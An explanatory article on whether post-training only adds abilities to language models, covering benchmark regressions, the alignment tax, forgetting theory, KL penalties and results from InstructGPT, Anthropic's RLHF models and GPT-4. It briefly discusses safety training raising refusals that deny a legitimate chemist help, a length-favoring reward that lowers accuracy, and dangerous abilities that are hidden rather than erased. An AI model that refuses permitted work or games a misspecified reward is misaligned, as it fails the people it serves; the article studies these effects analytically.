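# Does more post-training only add abilities to language models? Capability regressions from alignment-stage training

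## What it would mean for post-training only to add abilities

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The result is called a base model. During post-training, developers train the base model further so that it follows instructions, answers in a way people like, refuses some harmful requests and works through problems step by step. Public chatbots have gone through both phases.

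Every stage of post-training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the base model learned, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model keeps its old skills. Sometimes a stage leaves a model worse at something than it was before, which is called a regression. How common regressions are depends a good deal on what "only adds" means, and the phrase can be read in at least three ways, some much stronger than others.

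### The usual order of training

Pretraining takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with their training data and intermediate versions. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 47 days of pretraining and about 9 days of post-training. Pretraining only rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next, which makes a base model a poor assistant. When given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

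Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers show the model prompts with good replies and train it to give a high probability to each token of the reply. This is the pretraining objective applied to much narrower text. When the prompts are instructions, SFT is called instruction tuning.

Preference training rewards whole answers that people would choose over the alternatives. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then writes its own answers, and the reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

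The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards it if, for example, the code passes its unit tests or the number matches the known solution.

None of the three post-training stages, in its basic form, rewards a model for keeping abilities it already had. Developers have to arrange for that separately, by mixing in old data or penalizing drift. The practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) summarizes the stages as form, taste and judgment, a handy slogan that makes them sound like layers that sit neatly on top of one another.

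The order of post-training stages also varies. Lambert traces how recipes have changed through a few examples. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used roughly 10,000 instruction examples before RLHF. Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a small RL run on some 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a little SFT, a long RL run, more SFT on about 800,000 samples, and then more RL. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then train one final model to match all of them. With a recipe like that, there may be no single "before" and "after" to compare, and it is hard to tell which stage caused a regression in the released model.

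### Three strengths of "only adds"

The weakest version of the claim is that a model's average score across a set of standard tests (benchmarks) never falls from one stage to the next. A stronger version is that no individual benchmark score falls. The strongest is that the model never misses a question it once answered correctly. The first two versions don't imply the strongest, but on a fixed set of questions the strongest implies both of them, because a score can fall only if the model misses a question it used to get right.

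Suppose a model takes a test of five history questions and five arithmetic questions before and after a training stage.

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | H5 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 |
| After | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | 7 |

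The weakest claim holds because the total rises from 6 to 7. The middle claim fails because the history score drops from 4 to 3. The strongest claim fails on both H4 and A2. The loss of A2 is harder to notice because the arithmetic score doubles from 2 to 4, so anyone who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect that the model now misses an arithmetic question it used to get right.

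A drop like the one in history also happens in real models. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) took an 80-billion-weight model from the Qwen 3 family, which already followed instructions, and post-trained it further on legal material. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and by 0.7% on IFEval, a test of instruction following. But its performance on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4%, so a developer who checked only the first two scores would have wrongly called the training harmless.

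The strongest claim can fail by chance alone. Language models typically pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If a model answers each of 1,000 questions correctly with probability 0.9 and takes the test twice with no training in between, about 90 questions will be right the first time and wrong the second (1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1). The claim therefore has to be stated in probabilities (no question's chance of a correct answer goes down). Testing it requires sampling enough answers, or correcting for guessing, to distinguish a real loss from random variation.

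Even then, a finding of "no regression" covers only the abilities someone thought to measure, because nobody can test everything a base model could do.

### Losing an ability and no longer showing it

When a model gives a wrong answer after training, it may no longer be able to produce the right one under any prompt. Or it may still be able to, but by default it now answers too briefly, refuses, switches format or skips the working. Researchers use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show an ability it has, through a better prompt or a little extra training.

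Thede and colleagues build this distinction into their tests, which they sort into three categories. "Can" covers what a model does with ideal prompting, "will" covers what it does by default, and "how" covers whether it does the task in the required form, with a valid output format or a correct call to an outside tool. A model's "will" or "how" results can decline while its "can" results stay the same.

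A dispute from 2023 shows how easily testers can mistake a change in behavior for a lost ability. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and reported a steep fall in its ability to say whether a number is prime. All 500 of their test numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, ran the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", and in most cases neither worked through the divisions. The March version had therefore shown no real ability to identify primes, and the June version scored lower because its default guess had changed. The reported drop in coding had a similar cause. The June version put extra text around its code, and the test counted a reply as a success only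 if it ran exactly as written.

This distinction may not matter much to someone who uses the model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a frustrated user gets little comfort from hearing that the ability still exists but now needs a new prompt. The problem is worse for software, which can't rephrase a prompt as a person can. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says that an application built on a model can start to malfunction when the model's behaviour changes without notice.

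Whether an ability is hidden or erased matters a lot to researchers. One line of instructions may bring back a hidden ability, but restoring an erased one requires finding suitable data and retraining the model. The two cases also imply different accounts of what post-training does inside the network. If the ability is dangerous, a developer who assumes it has been erased when it is only hidden will think the model is safer than it is.

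The same doubt applies to gains. Lambert describes an elicitation view, in which most of a finished model's potential is already in the base model and post-training draws it out. His evidence includes OLMoE, a small Allen Institute model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the institute redid the post-training and kept most of the pretraining the same. If this view is right, post-training adds little in the strict sense, and many of its apparent losses could be failures of elicitation. But Lambert expects the view to hold mainly for light post-training, and to fit less well now that leading developers use far more computation for RL.

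### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety encountered the problem of regressions early, under the name "alignment tax". In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, markovial and Dakara define it as the extra developer time, extra computation or lost performance that an aligned system involves compared with an unaligned alternative. The tax can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's performance.

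Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a regression on some capability relative to an unaligned baseline. OpenAI saw this with InstructGPT, whose scores fell on some standard tests. The tax can also be negative, when alignment training raises a score. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, which Leike guessed for InstructGPT at 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release. This was about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once the team could reuse its data and code.

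Only the performance tax is a regression, and not every regression comes from trying to align a model. If RL on mathematics makes a model worse at history, the model has regressed, even though the training wasn't meant to align it.

Leike also proposed measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs during use to get back to the old level. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that always has to produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%.

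Some numbers make this less abstract. Say a model answered a certain kind of question correctly 75% of the time before safety training and 50% of the time after. Let it write two independent answers, and give it a checker that always picks a correct one if there is one. It now fails only when both answers are wrong, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, so it is back at 75% for double the computation. (Leike's second example, four answers on 10% of tasks, comes out at 40% in his post. By his own definition it should be 30%, since the model would have written the first of the four answers anyway.)

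The method is useful because it turns a vague complaint into a cost that a company can budget for. It depends on having a checker, since a second answer helps little when nobody can tell which of the two is better. The cost is most meaningful for abilities that training weakened. It breaks down for abilities that training erased, because no number of tries will produce a correct answer once the chance of one is zero.

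Leike cared about this tax because of commercial pressure. Customers who need a capability can switch to a competitor's model that is less aligned but better at it, and he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. He was less concerned about AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers. He could imagine accepting a tenfold or even hundredfold tax for those systems, depending on how much work they had to do.

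### Two opposed expectations

The standard pipeline makes sense only if the abilities gained at each stage accumulate. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an "implicit bet". Ettinger and colleagues report "observing gains at each stage" as the reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RL. Lambert writes that RL in particular tends to leave general abilities intact, citing Tülu 3, which maintained its performance across a broad set of tasks even though its RL run used only mathematics prompts. Later training sometimes even improves performance on earlier tasks, an effect called backward transfer.

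The central finding of research on continual learning, the study of models that learn one thing after another, is however that a neural network trained on something new can abruptly lose what it learned before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, and then trained it on the sums that include a two. After a single round of the second set, it could no longer answer the first set properly. It got worse even at 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

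A language model stores all its abilities in one set of weights, so an update that helps with a new task can disturb the internal patterns that an old task relied on. In the survey *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off between plasticity (learning new things) and stability (keeping the old ones). They apply it to post-training, where each round of updates "risks eroding what earlier rounds established".

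It is unclear how far the older results apply to language models. In the classical set-up, little or none of the old data is available when training on the new task begins. A developer who did the pretraining still has the old data and can mix some of it back in. A pretrained language model has also learned far more than a blank network trained on only 17 sums, and a new stage often exercises skills the model already has. These differences are reasons to expect less forgetting than in the 1989 experiments, but they don't rule it out.

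Both camps need some way to say how far a training stage has moved a model, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible answers. If P is the model after training and Q the model before,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer x. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the old model gives each a probability of 50%, and the new model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the new model had stayed at 50–50 it would be zero. Swap the roles of the two models and the result is about 0.51, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense, although practitioners often talk about it as one.

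In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Lambert describes the multiplier as controlling a tradeoff, in which a larger one keeps the model closer to its starting point but gives it less freedom to increase the reward. The penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. In the example, the divergence is 0.37 whether the answer that now has 90% is correct or wrong. Developers also compute the divergence on the prompts they train with, and a model can stay close to its starting point on those while moving far from it on others.

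## What theory allows and forbids

In theory, a model can learn a new task without getting worse at old ones. Suppose it can tell from the prompt whether a task is old or new. Then some policy (a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt) gives better answers to the new prompts and treats the old ones exactly as before, so its score on the old tasks doesn't fall.

*Memory Bounds for Continual Learning* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng, 2022) describes such a policy with two imaginary learners. Alice learns the early tasks and sends Bob a rule that fits them. Bob has the later tasks. If an input occurs in his tasks, he gives the answer they require, and otherwise he uses Alice's rule. The combined rule makes no mistakes on either set of tasks, as long as the tasks never contradict each other.

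A classifier can get worse at an old task without losing skill at it, if it starts mistaking that task's inputs for another's. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, studied models that sort inputs into classes learned over several tasks. The probability of picking the right class is the probability of picking the right task times the probability of picking the right class within that task. They proved that a model does well overall if and only if it does both well. Say a model gets 90% of an old task right when it recognizes the task, and training on a new task makes it mistake 5% of the old inputs for new ones. Its score on the old task drops to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, even though it still gets 90% right on the inputs it recognizes. The proof covers classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

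### Too little capacity, too little data

The combined policy may not fit into the model. Chen and colleagues proved that for some families of tasks, the memory a learner has to carry from one task to the next grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Learning these tasks in sequence then takes no less memory than training a separate model for each.

Going through the tasks repeatedly greatly reduces the memory needed. For k tasks and a permitted error rate of ε, the memory needed in a single pass grows with k/ε. With c passes, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces that factor with (k/ε)^(2/c). For 100 tasks and a 1% error rate, the factor is 10,000 in one pass, about 100 with four passes and about 10 with eight, ignoring constants and some slower-growing terms. Mixing old data into post-training is similar to making a further pass. The lower bound is a worst-case result, so it shows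 that hard families of tasks exist, but not that arithmetic, translation and polite conversation form one. It also doesn't establish when a network with billions of weights runs out of capacity.

A model can also forget an old task when it has enough capacity for both the old and new tasks, because the new data doesn't show which solution would work for both. A model with two weights, a and b, shows this. It multiplies the first input by a and the second by b, then adds the results. The old task has one example, where the input (1, 1) should give 2. The new task also has one, where (1, 0) should give 2. Setting a = 2 and b = 0 solves both.

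Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If both weights start at zero, training on the old example raises them together until a = 1 and b = 1. Training on the new example then changes only a, because the second input is zero and b has no effect on the error. Training stops at a = 2 and b = 1, where the model gets the new example right but gives 3 on the old one.

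Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, define a learner that avoids this by keeping the whole set of solutions to the old task (every pair of weights that adds up to 2) and searching only within that set for a solution to the new one. They prove that such a learner never forgets if the tasks share a best solution. If it stores too little to identify a shared solution, it will either forget or wrongly report that none exists. Keeping all the old data is sufficient, but an outsider who has only the weights doesn't have that data.

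This remains an ideal because nobody can compute the full set of solutions for a large network. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, proved that without any assumptions about the tasks, guaranteeing learning without forgetting is NP-hard, meaning that no one knows a method that solves every case quickly. Peng and colleagues point out that assuming a shared solution removes that obstacle. *Global Convergence of Continual Learning on Non-IID Data* (2025) proves that learning in sequence converges for some simple nonlinear models if a shared solution exists, and for linear regression even if none does. It leaves open the case of nonlinear models without a shared solution, which is probably the closest of these to a language model.

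### Prompts with two wanted answers

More capacity or data cannot resolve the conflict when two stages of training teach a model different answers to the same prompt. Kim and colleagues rule out such conflicts by assuming that different tasks never share inputs, but in post-training they sometimes do. After "What is the capital of France?", pretraining may teach the model to continue with another quiz question, while instruction tuning teaches it to answer "Paris". The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so a model that says "Paris" 95% of the time can continue the quiz at most 5% of the time.

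Few people mind losing the quiz. Developers also avoid much of this conflict by putting special markers around a user's message, so that a question in a chat is a different input from the same question on a web page.

Markers help less with safety training. A chemist and a poisoner can type the same question about a toxic compound, and a model given only the question has to treat them alike. If it refuses more often, both get less help. The developer intends the effect on the poisoner and would call the effect on the chemist a regression, but the same change in the model's response to that prompt causes both.

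### What preference training optimizes

Even where a lossless policy exists, training may be aiming at a different one. The usual objective of preference training combines a reward with the KL penalty. For a prompt x, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})$$

where r is the reward for answer y, π_old is the model before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could represent any policy at all, the best one would be

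$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the new probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute this π_new into the objective, which then becomes β ln Z(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_new). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_new. DPO starts from the same formula and turns it around, reading a reward off the change in an answer's probability.

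The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

This example uses a question with three possible answers and β = 0.5. The reward in the third column favors long answers. The last column shows the result if the reward is instead 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

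| Answer | Old probability | Reward favoring length | New probability | New probability if only correctness pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.605 |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.363 |
| Long, wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.033 |

With the reward that favors length, the numerators are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.5, 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.217 and 0.2 × e^1.6 ≈ 0.991, which sum to about 3.707. Dividing each by that sum gives the new probabilities. The mean reward rises from 0.46 to 0.81, so the training succeeded as measured by reward, but accuracy falls from 80% to 73%.

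The example has enough capacity and data and perfect optimization, so the damage comes from the assumed reward, which favors length. A long wrong answer scores 0.8 more than a short correct one, but a long correct answer scores only 0.2 more than a long wrong one. If the reward depends only on correctness, accuracy rises to about 97%, and the two correct answers keep their old ratio of five to three. In general, multiplying only the correct answers' probabilities by the same factor above one, then renormalizing, can't lower accuracy on that prompt.

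Strengthening the penalty is a less dependable fix. At β = 2, accuracy is 77%, which is better than 73% but still below its starting value. At β = 0.1, a much weaker penalty, accuracy is 92% because nearly all the probability goes to the highest-reward answer, which happens to be correct. If the long wrong answer had the highest reward, the same weak penalty would push accuracy towards zero.

In practice, preference training can reward length. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model on preference pairs. In most pairs, the preferred answer was roughly 200 words long and the rejected one about half that. Yuan divided each answer's log-probability by its length because otherwise the model could have scored well on those pairs through length alone.

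The formula also treats every prompt separately, so it can't predict whether a reward for correct arithmetic could make the model worse at history through the weights both tasks share. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the KL divergence on the new task predicts such losses well, but presents this as an empirical law.

### The alignment tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric account of the spillover. As a network processes text, each layer computes a list of d numbers, so each state of the layer is a point in d-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in a layer's space, so that moving the state along it makes the model behave more safely. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which the model's score on that capability rises fastest.

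Alignment training shifts the state by some amount, and the KL penalty limits how far, to a distance B. The safety gain ΔS is the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction, and the capability change ΔC is the part along the capability direction. If α is the angle between the two directions, the largest safety gain available for a given capability change is

$$\Delta S = \Delta C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

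At a right angle, a developer can move the full distance towards safety without affecting capability. At 120 degrees, the same move reduces capability by 0.5B. The developer can avoid that loss by changing direction slightly so that ΔC is zero, and still get sin 120° × B, or about 87% of the safety gain. In this picture, even a sizable overlap leaves room for safety training that doesn't reduce capability.

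Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions. For a single capability, this is cos² α. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but τ is also 1 when α is zero, where ΔS equals ΔC and safety and capability rise together. Improving safety lowers capability only when the two directions point partly against each other. Young does allow for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability helps safety, but τ alone doesn't distinguish this case from a trade-off, because squaring removes the sign of cos α. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give τ = 0.25, although a full move towards safety raises the capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120.

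The account also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. Some capabilities overlap with safety only because a network has to pack many features into limited space. If those overlaps are random, m such capabilities in a space of d dimensions add about m/d to the tax rate. Forty of them in 4,096 dimensions would add about 1%, and doubling the dimensions would halve that. Young expects the overlaps for arithmetic and translation to shrink this way. Other overlaps come from the tasks themselves and wouldn't shrink. Young's example is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does.

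*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* contains no experiments. It shows that several earlier findings fit its geometric account, but Young does not count them as evidence because any model with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too. Young proposes measuring the directions before alignment training and checking whether they predict which abilities decline most. A fair test would also have to keep the sign, which τ discards.

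Yuan's results come closest to a test. After preference training, the model's accuracy fell by 0.55 percentage points at extracting details from text in the style of financial filings, by 3.5 points at writing commands for software tools, and by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. Yuan suggests that such uneven losses may be an instance of Young's geometry. The support is weak because Yuan tested only three tasks, used training that didn't concern safety, and didn't measure the overlap that is supposed to explain the losses.

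Several of Young's assumptions could fail in a real model. Safety may not be a single direction, and the directions may rotate during training, so the results hold only for small changes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same geometry in a training method that removes the part of each safety update that lies along the capability directions. In the two-weight example, that correction would lower b as a rises and lead to the shared solution. The method recomputes the directions at intervals, and its guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning erodes safety, and argues that curvature defeats first-order protections of this kind.

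Young also uses the average shift across all inputs, which leaves out the variation between inputs that the possibility argument relies on. A model that changes its behavior only on dangerous prompts could still give the same answers to chemistry homework, even if the safety and chemistry directions overlap heavily, so the geometry would overstate its tax.

The theorems don't give the size of the losses in real models because they don't determine how well a particular network distinguishes prompts, which behaviors its training rewards by mistake, or how its abilities share weights. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reaches a compatible view from experimental evidence, which it treats as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that improving one must reduce the other.

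## What developers measured in their own training runs

Developers have copies of a model from before and after each stage of training, while outside researchers often see only the finished model. Developers' own reports are therefore the most direct evidence on regressions in commercial models, but the developers also chose the tests.

### InstructGPT

The best-known example of an alignment tax is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights in its largest version. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI used some 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors also ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its reward model on these rankings. For the RL stage, OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts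 and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm.

InstructGPT did very well on OpenAI's main measure, which was human preference. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full-size GPT-3.

Results on older academic tests were mixed. The table shows how the 175-billion-parameter model scored as training progressed. In SQuADv2 the model gets questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require comparing or adding up numbers in a passage. In HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible next sentence, and in RTE it decides whether a passage supports a conclusion. A "few-shot" prompt contains some solved examples, and a "zero-shot" prompt contains none.

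| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, few-shot | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

After ordinary PPO, the model scored 18 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points lower on translation, but about 10 points higher on RTE. So post-training lowered some of its benchmark scores, even though its users liked it far more than GPT-3.

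The drop between the SFT and PPO columns probably reflects a difference between two SFT runs as well as the effect of RL. The SFT column appears to describe a model trained for 16 passes over the contractors' answers, whereas PPO started from a separate model trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining text in the mix.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

OpenAI's remedy was to keep training the model on pretraining text during RL, a method that Ouyang and colleagues call PPO-ptx. It adds a third term to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty:

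$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{pretraining}}[\ln \pi(z)]$$

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the new term grows when the model gives that passage a higher probability. For every RL episode (one prompt and one answer), OpenAI drew eight pretraining examples, or about two million over the 256,000 episodes of a run. At each step, the company calculated one update from the rewards and another from the pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8, and added them. The two terms are on different scales, so γ doesn't show how much the pretraining text mattered relative to the reward.

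The SQuADv2 score recovered completely. Translation and few-shot DROP scores each regained about three-quarters of what they had lost, and the HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's. The whole run took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pretraining text. OpenAI tried it on the 1.3-billion-weight model, using GPT-3 as the reference and raising β as high as 2.0, a hundred times its default. The model still didn't fully recover on DROP or SQuADv2, and its reward fell sharply. With pretraining text, any γ of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced reward much less. This fits the weakness noted earlier, that KL penalties keep a model close to the reference only on the prompts used in training. A penalty applied on customers' requests for stories and brainstorming does little to preserve the model's French, but the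 pretraining data contains the kinds of text that those requests leave out.

The protection from mixing in pretraining text didn't last, however. OpenAI also trained the 1.3-billion-weight model for twice as long, with pretraining text in the mix and three random seeds. The model started out ahead of GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 but ended slightly behind on both.

Ouyang and colleagues warn that mixing pretraining text into PPO training may make undesirable behavior more likely where that text contains it. Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, are consistent with this. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the large model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time after ordinary PPO and 69% after PPO with pretraining text, compared with 25% for GPT-3. These figures come from an automatic grader that overstated the gains from PPO, so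 the six-point gap is only suggestive.

### How much of the loss was scoring?

OpenAI graded the reading tests by word overlap. The measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer) with recall R (the share of the reference answer's words that the model used):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that writes exactly that scores 100%. If it instead writes "The second largest group was people aged 25 to 44", the answer is still right, but only three of its ten words match the reference. Its precision is 0.3 and its recall is 1, so its score is 46%.

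OpenAI also cut off every answer at the first line break, so if a model opened with "Let's look at the percentages" and then started a new line, its actual answer would be lost. The SQuADv2 prompt included an instruction to write "Not in background" if the passage had no answer, so a polite explanation in other words could get little or no credit.

Post-training taught the model to write the sort of answer a customer would like, so some of the measured loss probably comes from a change in style. The clearest evidence is from DROP, where the zero-shot score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 at the SFT stage but the few-shot score didn't fall. The SFT model could still answer the questions when it saw examples of the expected form. In Thede and colleagues' terms, the zero-shot result is a "will" score and the few-shot result is a "can" score. Mixing pretraining text into PPO didn't repair the zero-shot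 score, which was still only 15.2.

The declines during PPO are harder to attribute to scoring. The few-shot DROP score fell by eight points at that stage, even though the prompt showed the model what a short answer looked like. HellaSwag requires no writing, because the grader compares the probabilities the model gives to four endings, yet the PPO model scored three points below GPT-3. On WSC, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the grader accepted any reply that contained the right name or was contained in it, so extra words did no harm. The few-shot score still fell from 79.8% to 65.4%, a difference of about 15 of 104 questions.

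The lower scores on HellaSwag and WSC suggest that PPO did reduce the models' abilities, though probably by less than the 18-point drop on SQuADv2 implies. Summarization would have been a useful further check, since long answers are normal there. But the rows for the two summarization tests are identical in all 12 columns of the published results, so at least one must be a copying error. OpenAI released the models' answers on the tests that involve writing, so someone could regrade them by meaning instead of word overlap.

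The recovery is ambiguous for the same reason. A word-overlap score would rise whether the pretraining text preserved the model's reading skills or GPT-3's habit of giving short answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also doubt how much these tests matter to customers. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is a fair point about the product as a whole, but a customer who needs French translation may still get worse translations than before.

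### Anthropic's alignment bonus

A month after OpenAI's study, Anthropic reported almost the opposite. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. They asked whether alignment training compromises a model's abilities, and for large models they answered "an almost-categorical no".

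Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models got worse after RLHF, which they describe as a severe alignment tax. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, did better than their base models in the zero-shot tests and about equally well in the few-shot ones. The exception was TriviaQA, where RLHF didn't help even the large models.

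The large RLHF models' zero-shot advantage over the base models disappeared in few-shot tests, where both saw solved examples. If RLHF had taught the large models new facts or better reasoning, they should have kept some of that advantage. RLHF seems instead to have taught them to do by default what the base models could already do with a good prompt.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in coding. It applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any code. The small models got worse at HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the large ones got better. At 52 billion weights, the RLHF model beat the base code model whether each got one try per problem or a hundred. But with a couple of code examples in its prompt, the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model.

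Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger networks forgot less, which could explain why size mattered. They also mention that the training data may have suited the large models better, because Anthropic had collected its human feedback mainly on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The test format may have contributed too, because listing the choices in multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

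In OpenAI's measurements, the largest model lost the most from ordinary PPO on both SQuADv2 and translation. On few-shot SQuADv2, the PPO models scored below GPT-3 by 10.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 10.0 at 6 billion and 17.8 at 175 billion. On translation, the gaps were 9.7, 5.5 and 13.4 points.

Several differences between the studies could account for this. Five of Anthropic's seven tests were multiple choice, where a wordy style doesn't lower the score. OpenAI also used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, and a large model may be better at finding answers that a small reward model overrates. It isn't clear from the two studies which difference mattered, but they show that large models can still lose abilities in alignment training.

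### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the GPT-4 base model with GPT-4 after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training hadn't substantially changed the base model's capability.

Some individual exam scores changed much more than the average. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13. Microeconomics dropped from 90.0% to 76.7%, while chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. These percentage changes are large partly because the exams are short. The microeconomics section has 30 questions, so the drop amounts to four answers. The model also wrote its explanations with some randomness, which may have affected the scores.

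The longest exam, with 1,080 questions from a self-assessment program for doctors, is more informative. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, about 34 fewer correct answers. If the two models had been tested on separate, equally difficult questions, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Because both answered the same questions, comparing their individual answers could be more conclusive, but OpenAI published only the totals.

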